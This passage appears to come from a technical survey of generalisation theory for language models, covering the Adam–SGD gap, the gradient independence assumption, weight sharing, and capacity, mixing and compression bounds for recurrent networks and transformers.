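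The number of steps may explain why SGD works so well with small batches. Marek and colleagues trained a smaller model on 600 million tokens in sequences of 512, which takes about 1,100 steps with 1,024 sequences per batch and 1.2 million steps with one sequence per batch. In the quadratic example, 1,100 steps would leave 98% of the error for the rarest word, while 1.2 million would remove nearly all of it. This is only an inference, since noisy small batches may require a smaller step size. Srećković and colleagues found that the gap narrows with more steps, but concluded that class imbalance does not directly explain why SGD works so well with small batches.

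Word frequencies are not the only cause of Adam's advantage over SGD either. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on human DNA, which has an almost uniform vocabulary of five symbols, and SGD's final loss was about 11% higher than Adam's. In a language model with 50 million weights, using Adam only for the output table closed 69% of the gap in training loss, and using it only for the input embeddings closed 33%.

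Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* that uneven gradients in the output table also limit SGD's step size at large batch sizes. They clipped the gradients to control this unevenness and the sudden spikes during training, which let them train a model with 7 billion weights at a step size of 300, in batches of a million tokens. The gap between its validation loss and Adam's fell from more than 50% to about 2.3%.

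The success of SGD therefore does not bring the stability theorems much closer to practice. Srećković and colleagues used step sizes between 0.25 and 1 for up to 160,000 steps, so the step sizes in the longest runs add up to tens of thousands. In the earlier non-convex example from the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, the step sizes could add up to only 1.37.

Adam creates a different problem for a stability proof. Suppose a word occurs in only one batch, and its row in a separate input table has a zero gradient at all other times. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which control how long Adam averages the gradients and their squares, the row's update $s$ steps later is about

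$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^{s} \approx 0.45\,\eta\cdot 0.923^{\,s}$$

in each coordinate. The total is about $5.8\eta$, and the size of the gradient has cancelled out. At a step size of 0.003, a single occurrence moves a row of 768 numbers by a distance of about 0.5.

Under plain SGD, averaging over a batch of a million tokens divides the influence of a single occurrence of a rare word by a million. Adam undoes this division, as long as the gradient is large compared with the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator. This lets the model learn rare words quickly, but also lets one document strongly affect their embeddings. A stability proof for Adam therefore cannot assume that an example with a small gradient has little influence.

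Adam can also settle on the wrong probabilities. In the output table, a rare token receives a small downward push at almost every step and a large upward push when it occurs. Adam's scaling is strongest just after the token occurs, so it suppresses the upward push more than the later downward ones. Kar solves a simplified case exactly, for a closely related method without momentum and a token that appears at regular intervals. The token's predicted probability, divided by its true frequency, approaches

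$$\frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB},$$

where $q$ is the token's frequency and $B$ is the number of tokens per batch. A smaller step size does not reduce the bias. For the rarest of our 50,000 words, with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and batches of 4,096 tokens, the ratio is 0.11. With batches of a million tokens it is 0.99, so the effect disappears at the batch sizes of large training runs.

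In Kar's simulations, tokens that appeared at random intervals had an even larger bias when $\kappa$ was well above 1, while SGD had almost none. Such a bias raises both the training risk and the population risk, so a bound on the generalisation gap would not reveal it. A theorem about the model with the lowest training risk would not apply to the trained model.

### Random weights and their transposes

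Another kind of reuse complicates the theory of very wide networks. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose $W^\top$. The *gradient independence assumption* greatly simplifies calculations by replacing $W^\top$ with the transpose of a fresh, independent random matrix. The assumption is false for the actual network, but calculations that use it often give the right answer in the limit of infinite width.

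A small network shows when it fails. Let $W$ be a matrix with $n$ rows $W_i$ and independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/n$, let $x$ have length 1, and let the network compute

$$f(x) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\,(W_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Its gradient with respect to $x$ has the component $\sum_i u_i(W_i\cdot x)^2$ along $x$. If every output weight $u_i$ is 1, this component is close to 1. With an independent copy of $W$ in the backward pass, it would typically be 0.01 for $n = 10{,}000$. But if the $u_i$ are random signs, the terms cancel and the true component is also small, typically 0.017, which makes the dependence between $W$ and its transpose hard to detect.

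Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, proved that this holds more generally. For feed-forward networks, the assumption gives correct gradient calculations if the output layer is independent of the other weights and has mean zero. It can fail if the last layer averages the hidden units, as in the example with $u_i = 1$. For recurrent networks, a theory with separate weights at each position agrees with the shared-weight theory in simple architectures, but not in general for gated ones, where some units control how much of the state passes through.

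The 2019 paper also proved that the neural tangent kernel of a randomly initialised network approaches a fixed limit as the width grows. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) proves a version of this result for all standard architectures, including recurrent networks and transformers. The calculation can assume gradient independence if the output layer has mean zero, is independent of all other parameters, and is not used elsewhere in the network. The underlying rule for a single matrix $W$, given in *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021), is that the products $Wx$ behave like simple Gaussian vectors if the inputs $x$ do not depend on any product with $W^\top$.

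These results allow the network to reuse hidden weights at many positions. Tied embeddings appear to violate the condition as worded, because the output layer is also the input embedding table. The assumption may still give correct answers for tied embeddings, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the small network above, for example, the terms would still cancel if we used $x$ itself as the output vector, provided its entries are random with mean zero.

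Tying the input and output embeddings changes the model's initial predictions. Transformers have *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, so part of the current token's embedding reaches the output table directly. If embeddings have length 1 and we ignore the final normalisation, this part adds 1 to the score of the current token. With 10,000 dimensions, it typically adds about $\pm0.01$ to the score of any other token. The untrained model is therefore biased towards repeating the current token. Yang's 2019 theorem, which shows that the outputs of a wide random network form a Gaussian process, assumes that the output layer is sampled independently, so a kernel theory for tied models would need a separate calculation.

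A more serious limitation for text, whether or not the embeddings are tied, is that the kernel treats all distinct words as equally different. At initialisation, all rows of the embedding matrix have the same distribution. Relabelling the words therefore leaves the limiting kernel unchanged, so it can depend only on which positions contain the same word. "The cat slept" is then as similar to "The dog slept" as it is to "The tax slept". A network that stays in the kernel regime cannot learn that "cat" and "dog" are related, although such relations are one of the main things that trained embeddings represent.

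### The benefits of sharing

Sharing also makes generalisation easier, because there are fewer weights to learn and each is trained on more data. A table of 50,000 embeddings with 768 numbers each has 38.4 million weights. Separate tables for 1,024 positions would have 39 billion, and each table would be trained only on the tokens at its own position. Tying the input and output tables removes another 38.4 million weights, which shortens the model's description by about 77 megabytes at 16 bits per weight.

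For linear predictors, we can calculate the effect on capacity. Take $n$ sequences of $T$ positions, inputs of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most $D$, and attach an independent coin flip to every position. The Rademacher complexity is at most

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt{nT}} \;\text{ with one shared predictor}, \qquad \frac{D}{\sqrt n} \;\text{ with a separate predictor for each position}.$$

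For $T = 1{,}000$, sharing makes the bound 32 times smaller. This calculation treats each position as a separate example. If the independent examples are whole documents, all positions in a document share one coin flip, and the advantage can disappear when the inputs at different positions are similar.

Sharing can also help with rare words, because the layers above the embedding matrix learn from the whole corpus how to turn an embedding into predictions. If a noun has occurred only twice, training has to find a suitable place for it among the other embeddings, but it doesn't have to learn the grammar of nouns again. If the layers responded to only ten directions of a 768-dimensional embedding space, the two occurrences would have to determine ten numbers instead of 768.

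Kong and colleagues use the same idea when they assume that words with similar meanings have nearby embeddings and similar next-token probabilities. Without such structure, a model has to learn each context separately. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives $1.25\times10^{14}$ possible three-token contexts, so a trillion tokens of text would contain each one 0.008 times on average.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Shared Embeddings*, turned this kind of borrowing into a training method with a generalisation bound. During SGD, they randomly replace some embeddings with others from the same table. The replacement may favour related items, such as films with the same actors, or choose uniformly from the whole table. With replacement probabilities $p(j,k)$, the method approximately minimises

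$$S_n(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n\sum_k p(j_i,k)\,\ell(E_k, y_i; w),$$

where $j_i$ is the item in example $i$, $y_i$ is its label and $E_k$ is the embedding of item $k$. For text, $j_i$ and $k$ stand for whole sequences of tokens.

Let $\hat w$ be the exact minimiser of this objective and $w^*$ any fixed alternative. For losses between 0 and $b$ and independent examples, their theorem, divided by $n$ to express it as an average, guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

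$$R(\hat w) \le R(w^*) + 2\mathcal B + 4\rho + b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The term $\rho$ is the expected value of a Rademacher complexity smoothed by the replacements. The bias $\mathcal B$ is the largest average change in loss that the replacements cause for any allowed weights.

An extreme case shows how much smoothing can help. Suppose the model assigns a number between $-1$ and $1$ to each of 50,000 equally common words, and there are a million examples. Without smoothing, the Rademacher complexity is about 0.18. If the words form groups of 100 and training replaces each word with a random member of its group, only the 500 group averages matter, and the complexity falls to about 0.018. The model can no longer use differences between words in the same group, and the bias term accounts for that loss.

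The bias term is a serious obstacle for long texts. Wu and colleagues typically replace about 1% of the embeddings, so in a context of 512 tokens, the probability that at least one token changes is 99.4%. The bias is a worst case over all allowed weights, which could include weights that detect altered text and give absurd predictions for it. With a maximum loss of 15.4 nats, $\mathcal B$ could exceed 10 nats, and the bound would be vacuous.

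Wu and colleagues tested the method by training a transformer to translate from English into German on about 4.5 million sentence pairs, with a replacement probability of 1%. Translation quality improved on 10 of 11 annual test sets. On the last five, the average gain was 0.92 points of BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The theorem covers the exact minimiser of the smoothed objective rather than the weights that SGD finds, so it does not guarantee this improvement.

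## Bounds for recurrent networks and transformers

Using one weight at many positions can give a network an enormous Lipschitz constant, which makes stability bounds useless. Capacity bounds are based on how many noticeably different functions the network can compute, regardless of the training algorithm. A large Lipschitz constant weakens them much less, because they depend mainly on its logarithm.

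This count is the *covering number* $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$: the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. A class of $\mathcal N$ functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ has a Rademacher complexity of at most $\sqrt{2\ln\mathcal N/n}$ on $n$ examples, and rounding every function to its nearest representative adds at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a network has $p$ weights in a ball of radius $r$, and moving the weights by a distance of 1 changes the output by at most $\Lambda$. A sufficiently fine grid of weight settings then gives

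$$\ln \mathcal N(\varepsilon) \le p\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{2r\Lambda}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, raising $\Lambda$ from 1 to a million raises the logarithm on the right from 5.3 to 19.1, so the complexity bound less than doubles. The bound's dependence on the number of weights, however, is not logarithmic.

### Recurrent networks

Chen, Li and Zhao (2018), in *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this idea to networks with the hidden state

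$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + A x_t).$$

A third matrix turns $h_t$ into the output at position $t$. The network trains on $n$ independent sequences, but the tokens within a sequence may depend on each other in any way. The bound depends on the *spectral norm* $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The table gives the order of the gap for classification at position $t$, leaving out logarithms and the norms of the other matrices. The margin $\gamma$ is how far the correct class's score must exceed every other score for a training prediction to count as fully correct.

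| Spectral norm of $W$ | Chen and colleagues | Best earlier bound |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | $\frac1\gamma\sqrt{p/n}$ | $\frac{t^2}{\gamma}\sqrt{p/n}$ |
| Equal to 1 | $\frac{t}{\gamma}\sqrt{p/n}$ | $\frac{t^2}{\gamma}\sqrt{p/n}$ |
| Above 1 | $\frac{p^{1/4}\sqrt t}{\gamma}\sqrt{p/n}$ | $\frac{t^2\|W\|^t}{\gamma}\sqrt{p/n}$ |

For $\|W\| = 1.1$, 100 positions and 30,000 weights, the earlier bound multiplies $\sqrt{p/n}$ by about 140 million and the new one by about 130. The output's sensitivity to the weights grows like $\|W\|^t$ in both cases, but the new bound depends only on the square root of its logarithm, which grows like $\sqrt t$. It also helps that tanh keeps every coordinate of the hidden state between $-1$ and 1, so the state cannot grow exponentially. ReLU units have no such limit, so the exponential factor returns for them.

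Chen and colleagues also show that gating, as in LSTM networks, can add decaying factors that weaken the dependence on length and size.

Even in the best case, the bound is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$. With a margin of 1, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100 training sequences per weight, ignoring constant factors. The theorem holds for every network in the class, so it covers the weights that SGD finds if their norms are within the stated limits. It uses no other property of SGD and does not show that training keeps $\|W\|$ below 1.

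*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao, 2025) shows that if a recurrent network minimises the next-token loss, no test of limited complexity that reads only $k$ tokens can reliably distinguish the network's continuation of a held-out document from the real one. The network size required grows polynomially with $k$ and does not depend on the document's length. Again, the theorem does not establish whether SGD reaches such a minimiser.

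### Transformers and sequence length

An attention layer has no long product over positions, so its capacity should depend much less on sequence length. Let $x_1,\dots,x_T$ be the token vectors, each with norm at most $B_x$. If every attention score changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the attention weights change by at most $2\varepsilon$ in total, however many tokens there are. The layer's output is a weighted average of transformed token vectors, so it also changes little if every transformed vector changes little. Approximating the layer's matrices well on each token separately is therefore enough to approximate its output.

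Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, recounts that Edelman and colleagues proved a bound in 2022 that grows logarithmically with the sequence length, and that Trauger and Tewari then removed the dependence on length entirely. One way to see why this is possible is to cover the matrices instead of their outputs on particular tokens. If two matrices differ by at most $\varepsilon/B_x$ in spectral norm, their outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every allowed token. The number of matrices needed in the cover therefore does not depend on how many tokens the data contain.

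For $k\times d$ matrices with spectral norm at most $B_w$ and rank at most $r$, Truong proves

$$\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon) \le r(d+k-r)\,\ln\frac{CB_xB_w}{\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant. The factor $r(d+k-r)$ is the number of free parameters in such a matrix. In a model of width 768 with 12 attention heads, the product of a head's query and key matrices, which determines its attention scores, usually has rank at most 64. It then has about 94,000 free parameters, compared with 590,000 for an unrestricted matrix. Truong also improves the rate in the number $n$ of independent sequences from $\ln n/\sqrt n$ to $1/\sqrt n$.

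These theorems cover a single layer that makes one prediction per sequence. Even without a dependence on length, $n$ still counts sequences, not tokens.

### Faster rates and their conditions

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim to improve the rate from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$, also for multi-layer transformers. They use the *offset Rademacher complexity*, which subtracts a penalty for large values:

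$$\mathbb E\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\sigma_i h(x_i) - \beta h(x_i)^2\big)\right].$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are the usual coin flips, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. A function with large values can match the flips more strongly, but it also pays more. For one fixed function, averaging over the flips gives

$$\mathbb E\exp\Big(2\beta\sum_i(\sigma_ih(x_i)-\beta h(x_i)^2)\Big)\le \exp\Big(\sum_i(2\beta^2-2\beta^2)h(x_i)^2\Big) = 1.$$

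For $\mathcal N$ functions, the offset complexity is therefore at most $\ln\mathcal N/(2\beta n)$. For a million functions with values between $-1$ and $1$, 10,000 examples and $\beta = \tfrac12$, this bound is 0.0014, while the bound on the ordinary complexity is 0.053.

To apply this to transformers, Li and colleagues bound the excess risk by a constant times $(1+\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon))/n$, plus a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. In a single layer, the constant grows in proportion to the number of heads. In a multi-layer network with normalised outputs it does not grow with depth, but the covering number does. The sensitivity of the output to an early layer contains a factor of the form

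$$L_\sigma B_cB_v(1+4B_{QK})$$

for every later layer. $L_\sigma$ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, and the three other symbols limit the norms of the layer's matrices. If all four are 1, the factor is 5, and twelve layers multiply to about 244 million. In the version of the bound that limits the matrices' ranks, this product appears only inside a logarithm, where it contributes about 19. The total then depends mainly on the sum of the ranks over all layers. The covering estimate that Li and colleagues assume omits the matrix dimensions, so their constants have to contain them, and the bound is essentially the number of free parameters divided by $n$.

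The version that limits norms instead of ranks appears to contain a mistake. A preceding lemma bounds $\ln\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ by a constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the theorem uses the logarithm of such a bound where it should use the bound itself. Without the extra logarithm, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a rate of $n^{-1/3}$, which is slower than $1/\sqrt n$.

The fast rate also cannot hold for all the losses that Li and colleagues allow, which include the absolute error. Suppose that all inputs are identical and the label is 1 with probability 0.5005 and 0 otherwise. The best prediction is 1. With a million examples, there is a 16% chance that zeros are more common in the training set. The model with the lowest training error then predicts 0 and has an excess risk of 0.001. The average excess risk is therefore about 0.00016, or 160 times $1/n$. If the probability of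 a 1 approaches 0.5 as $n$ grows, the average excess risk can fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$. A rate of $1/n$ is possible under further conditions, such as a squared loss and a convex class, but a Lipschitz loss alone does not guarantee it when the labels are noisy.

### Pre-training on dependent tokens

The previous bounds count whole sequences. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, a different group, try to benefit from every token in $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens. They assume that each sequence is φ-mixing and that $\varphi(k)$, the dependence remaining after $k$ tokens, falls at an exponential or stretched-exponential rate. For the transformer with the lowest training risk, their bound on the excess risk has the form

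$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,dH\tau}{NT}} + G\sqrt{\frac{dV}{NT}} + M\left(\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_\varphi\ln(2/\delta)}{2T}} + 4D\right),$$

up to constants in the first term. The network has $p$ weights, width $d$ and $H$ attention heads, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens. The loss is at most $M$ and has Lipschitz constant $G$ with respect to the model's output. The number $D$ measures how much the distributions of different sequences differ, and $\tau$ is the logarithm of a product with one factor per layer, so it grows roughly in proportion to the depth. Earlier bounds on the logarithm of the covering number grew exponentially with depth.

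Vocabulary size is a minor problem here. With $V = 50{,}000$, a width of 2,048 and a trillion tokens, the square root in the second term is only 0.01. The first term is harder to control. For a billion weights and 16 heads, it is about 5.7 even before including the factor $\tau$ and the constants.

The fourth term falls only when the sequences become longer, not when there are more of them. The constant $C_\varphi$ is the square of $1+2\sum_k\varphi(k)$. Even if all tokens were independent, so that $C_\varphi = 1$, the term would be 0.66 nats for a maximum loss of 15.4 nats, sequences of 1,000 tokens and $\delta = 0.05$. If $\varphi(k)$ halves every ten tokens, the term rises to 19 nats, which exceeds the maximum loss, so the bound is vacuous however large the corpus is.

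This term seems to arise because the first two terms count each token separately. If we treated each sequence as one example, we could apply Hoeffding's inequality without a mixing assumption and this term would disappear, but the capacity terms would shrink with $N$ instead of $NT$.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on Chinese text with a vocabulary of 6,400 tokens. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss in nats. For a model with 29 million weights, it depended strongly on the sequence lengths in training and testing:

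| Training length | Test length 64 | Test length 128 | Test length 256 | Test length 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.10 | 69.35 | 1,578 | 316,024 |
| 128 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 224 | 130,614 |
| 256 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 24,343 |
| 512 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.24 | 1.49 |

The theorem applies when training and test sequences have the same length, and in those cases the perplexities are 1.10, 1.31, 1.08 and 1.49, which show no improvement with length. Li and colleagues take the results as confirmation that longer training sequences improve generalisation, but the models trained on short sequences did far worse on texts of 512 tokens than random guessing, which has a perplexity of 6,400. Those models had never seen the later positions, a change of distribution that the theorem does not cover.

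The perplexities are also surprisingly low. A value of 1.49 means 0.4 nats per token, compared with about 2 nats for typical text. Many of the test tokens must therefore have been very easy to predict, perhaps because of padding.

With 512 tokens in both training and testing, more data lowered perplexity, from 3.17 with 50% of the training sequences to 1.95 with 75% and 1.49 with all of them. Larger models also did better, with a perplexity of 5.76 for 2 million weights and 1.05 for 310 million. The improvement with size is compatible with a capacity term that grows with the number of weights, because the bound is on excess risk relative to the best model of the same size, and a larger class may contain a better model.

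### Error on old and new contexts

Yüksel and Flammarion (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*, clarify what the mixing assumption is needed for. They study text from an *order-$k$ Markov chain*, in which the distribution of the next token depends only on the last $k$ tokens. They analyse the model with the lowest training risk in a class whose output scores are bounded and Lipschitz.

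They separate the prediction error on contexts in the training text (in-sample) from the error on new contexts (out-of-sample). The in-sample error falls with the number of tokens at the best possible rate. The out-of-sample error has an additional term that depends on how fast the chain mixes. The two errors essentially correspond to token-wise risk and fresh-document risk.

Suppose a source switches between English and French once every ten million tokens on average. A training text of a million tokens will probably be in only one language. Adding more tokens from the same stretch lowers the in-sample error without improving predictions in the other language.

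Yüksel and Flammarion's error bounds depend on the statistical complexity of the model class and need not grow exponentially with $k$, although they do for a table of context frequencies. Yüksel and Flammarion also discuss the possibility of rates that do not depend on mixing. Their analysis uses a condition called *rephrasability*, which Yüksel describes as a looser version of mixing. Like the other results, the theorem does not establish whether SGD finds the model with the lowest training risk.

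### The cost of a long context

A longer context gives a model more information, but it also makes every token of the training text affect more predictions. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* includes this effect in a bound that depends on the training algorithm. The data are $N$ independent sequences of $T$ tokens, each from a process with finite memory. The model reads the last $\rho$ tokens, and its output scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. The expected generalisation gap is then at most

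$$\big(2B(1+2\rho)+\ln V\big)\sqrt{\frac{\tau_{\min}\,I(S;W)}{2NT}},$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $I(S;W)$ is the mutual information between the training set and the trained weights. The number $\tau_{\min}$ measures mixing. If $\tau(\delta)$ is the number of steps after which the distributions from any two starting states differ by at most $\delta$, then $\tau_{\min}$ is the lowest value of $\tau(\delta)\big(\frac{2-\delta}{1-\delta}\big)^2$ over all $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For independent tokens it is 4.

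The context factor comes from counting the losses that change when we replace one token:

- The token's own prediction loss lies between 0 and $2B+\ln V$, so it changes by at most that much.
- The token also appears in the contexts of up to $\rho$ later predictions. In each of them, the score of the correct token and the logarithm of the softmax denominator can both change by at most $2B$, so the loss changes by at most $4B$.

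The changes add up to at most $2B + \ln V + 4B\rho = 2B(1+2\rho)+\ln V$. Because the loss of a sequence is an average over $T$ tokens, changing one token changes the loss by at most this amount divided by $T$. Given these limits, a concentration inequality for Markov chains bounds how far a fixed model's loss can differ from its expected value. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then extends the bound to the trained model, as it does for independent examples.

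With $B = 10$, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 1,000 tokens, the resulting factor is about 40,000. For the bound to be 0.1 nats, the weights could contain only about 3 nats of information about the corpus, even if it had a trillion independent tokens.

The paper also proves a refined version in which the factor is only $2B+\ln V$, or 31 in this example. It replaces $\tau_{\min}$ with $\tilde\tau_{\min}$, the corresponding number for the whole history of $\rho$ tokens. This version still depends on the context length through the mixing term. The newest token in a history remains in the window for the next $\rho-1$ steps, so two histories that end in different tokens must differ throughout that time. Therefore $\tilde\tau_{\min}$ is at least $4\rho$, and the bound still grows at least like $\sqrt\rho$ if the information stays the same. In the example, the weights could contain at most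 about 5,300 nats, or less than a kilobyte.

Treating each sequence as one independent example would give

$$(2B+\ln V)\sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2N}}$$

without any assumption about mixing. The refined bound is better only if the sequences are longer than $\tilde\tau_{\min}$. For a context of 1,000 tokens, this means more than 4,000 tokens at the very least.

### Is the information ever computed for SGD?

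$I(S;W)$ depends on the algorithm, so this bound could in principle give a result specific to SGD. However, the paper does not compute $I(S;W)$ for SGD or any other training method. Because exact weights can contain infinite information, it first replaces the trained weights with a compressed version $\hat W$ whose generalisation gap is nearly the same on average. It then bounds the information in $\hat W$ using only the norms of the weight matrices, so the explicit bounds are the same for every algorithm whose weights stay within the same norm limits.

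The compression is worked out for linear predictors and one-layer attention. It projects the rows of the weight matrices onto random directions, discards small rows and adds noise. A prediction counts as correct only if the probability of the true token exceeds that of every alternative by a certain factor, whose logarithm is the margin $\theta$. For attention matrices with norms controlled by a constant $C$, the refined bound is of order

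$$\frac{C^4\rho}{\theta^2}\sqrt{\frac{\tilde\tau_{\min}\ln(\rho VNT)}{NT}}.$$

The expression depends on the vocabulary size only through a logarithm, but on the norm through its fourth power. For $C = 10$, $\theta = 1$, a context of 100 tokens, $\tilde\tau_{\min} = 400$ and a trillion tokens, it is about 130, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The virtual-noise bounds for SGD could give a different estimate of $I(S;W)$, but they have their own requirements on curvature and gradient noise.

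### Experiments with context length

The same paper tests whether longer contexts widen the gap in practice. For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, six-layer transformers with tied embeddings and a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens were trained on 8% of the original training stories. A separate model was trained for each context length from 2 to 128 tokens, with the same number of gradient steps. Training and test loss both fell as context length increased over most of this range, but training loss fell faster, so the gap widened, especially for the longest contexts.

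The second experiment used ETTh2, a series of hourly measurements from an electrical transformer. The measurements were rounded to 20 levels, and a two-layer attention model predicted the next level. The test loss fell from about 0.82 with a 2-hour context to a minimum of about 0.73 at around 32 hours, then rose slightly. The generalisation gap grew from about 0.07 with the shortest context to 0.17 with the longest. A separate analysis found no statistically supported benefit from more than about 24 hours of history.

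Both experiments match the theorem in the direction of the effect but not its size. As the context grows from 2 to 128, the factor $1+2\rho$ grows 51-fold and $\sqrt\rho$ grows 8-fold, while the measured gap on ETTh2 grew about 2.4-fold. The information in the weights may also have changed with the context, but nobody measured it. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of overlapping contexts from the simpler possibility that longer contexts are more distinctive and so easier to memorise.

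### A statistical model of text

Better rates are possible if we assume more about language than mixing. Kong and colleagues assume that every document follows the rule

$$\Pr(\text{next token} = v) \propto \exp\big(g(\text{recent tokens})\cdot\phi(v) + h(\text{recent tokens})\cdot\psi(v)\big).$$

The function $g$ represents general linguistic patterns and is the same for all documents. The function $h$ is drawn at random for each document and represents its context, such as friends meeting in a bar. The vectors $\phi(v)$ and $\psi(v)$ are two embeddings of the token $v$. Both functions are smooth and depend on the recent tokens only through their embeddings, so similar words lead to similar predictions.

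Without this structure, a model would have to learn each document's own patterns from exact repetitions. In a document of $T$ tokens with a vocabulary of size $V$, a given sequence of $r$ tokens occurs about $T/V^r$ times on average, so the excess risk of a frequency table is at least of order $V^r/T$. For pairs of tokens in a book of 131,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, $V^r/T$ is about 19,000, so the table is useless.

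In Kong and colleagues' model, the transformer with the lowest training risk on $n$ documents has an expected excess risk of order

$$\frac Vn + n^{-\frac{2a}{2a+D}} + T^{-\frac{2b}{2b+(m-1)r}} + V^{-\frac{2b}{m-1}},$$

up to logarithms. Here $a$ and $b$ measure the smoothness of $g$ and $h$, with $b \le 1$, and $D$ is the total number of coordinates that $g$ takes as input. The function $h$ reads the last $r$ tokens, whose embeddings $\psi$ lie on a sphere in $m$ dimensions. The first term is the cost of learning the embeddings, the second that of learning $g$ and the third that of inferring $h$ from the current document. The last one reflects the gaps between a finite number of embeddings.

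For $b = 1$, $m = 3$ and $r = 2$, the third term is $T^{-1/3}$, or about 0.02 for the same book, before constants. The transformer achieves this by pooling similar contexts. Suppose each word is similar to 1% of the vocabulary and words are about equally common. Then about 13 of the book's earlier two-word contexts are similar to the current one, while the expected number of exact matches is only 0.00005. To predict the next word, an attention layer can average over the words that followed the similar contexts, weighting the closest matches most. Statisticians call this a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and Kong and colleagues prove that suitable attention weights can compute it.

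The rate looks much worse with larger embeddings. If $g$ depends on four tokens with 64-dimensional embeddings and $a = 2$, then $D = 256$, and halving the second term requires about $4\times10^{19}$ times as many documents. Kong and colleagues note that additional assumptions could avoid this slow rate, for instance that $g$ combines simpler functions of a few variables.

A more basic limitation is that $g$ and $h$ are bounded. If every score lies between $-3$ and 3, no token can have a probability above $e^6/V$, or 0.8% for a vocabulary of 50,000, but real text often has one nearly certain continuation. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this and present their model as a starting point for analysis, not a way to generate text.

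Their proof also chooses the attention weights by hand. It shows that a good transformer exists and that the one with the lowest training risk does about as well, given enough documents. Kong and colleagues point out that adding the optimisation error would extend the result to an imperfectly trained model, but that error would still need a bound for SGD.

Results that account for the training algorithm concern much smaller models. Li and colleagues cite 2023 work by Deora and colleagues that uses stability arguments for a single layer of multi-head attention. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* lists a 2026 bound by Mwigo and Dasgupta for a shallow transformer trained by gradient descent in the lazy-training (or kernel) regime.

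## Bounds computed for real language models

Capacity bounds are usually vacuous for transformers of realistic size, but researchers have computed non-vacuous bounds for language models with up to 70 billion weights by compressing the trained model. The bound then depends on the length of that one model's description.

### The code-length bound

Before looking at the training data, we fix a program that turns strings of bits into models. The program may contain the architecture, the random starting weights and a decompression method. The code length $L(h)$ of a model $h$ is the number of bits in the string that produces it. No valid string may be the beginning of another, so it is always clear where a string ends.

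If we feed the program fair coin flips, they spell out the string for $h$ with probability $2^{-L(h)}$. At most one valid string can match any series of flips, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. We can therefore use them as the unequal shares of the failure probability in the bound that favours simple models. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model then satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

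where $m$ is the number of independent examples and $\Delta$ is the length of the interval that contains the loss.

The proof does not use the training algorithm, so the bound holds for the final weights whether the model was trained with SGD, Adam or any other method, and after any number of passes. But the bound does not explain why training would produce a model with a short description.

The description has to be very short if the examples are documents. With ten million documents and a maximum loss of 15.4 nats, guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 nat requires a description of at most about 120,000 bits. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, so that is about a thousandth of a bit per weight.

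### Whole documents

In their document-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues reached this degree of compression by training GPT-2 from scratch in a restricted form, which they call SubLoRA. Most weights keep their random starting values, which the decoder can reproduce from a seed. In the attention layers and the output layer, training adds a product $UV$ of two thin matrices to each starting matrix. A fixed random matrix maps one much shorter vector $w$ to all the entries of these thin matrices, and training adjusts only $w$. Near the end, training rounds the entries of $w$ to a few levels, and an arithmetic code then gives the most common levels the shortest descriptions.

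The smoothing weight $\alpha$, the share of probability that goes to the uniform distribution, is also part of the description, so it can be chosen after training. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the maximum loss but raises the training risk. To save computation, Lotfi and colleagues measured the training risk on only 10,000 documents and added a Hoeffding margin for the sampling error. This took 45 minutes on one graphics processor instead of three days on eight.

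The results for GPT-2 small, in bits per token (one bit is 0.69 nats), were:

| Form of the model | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Thin matrices only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
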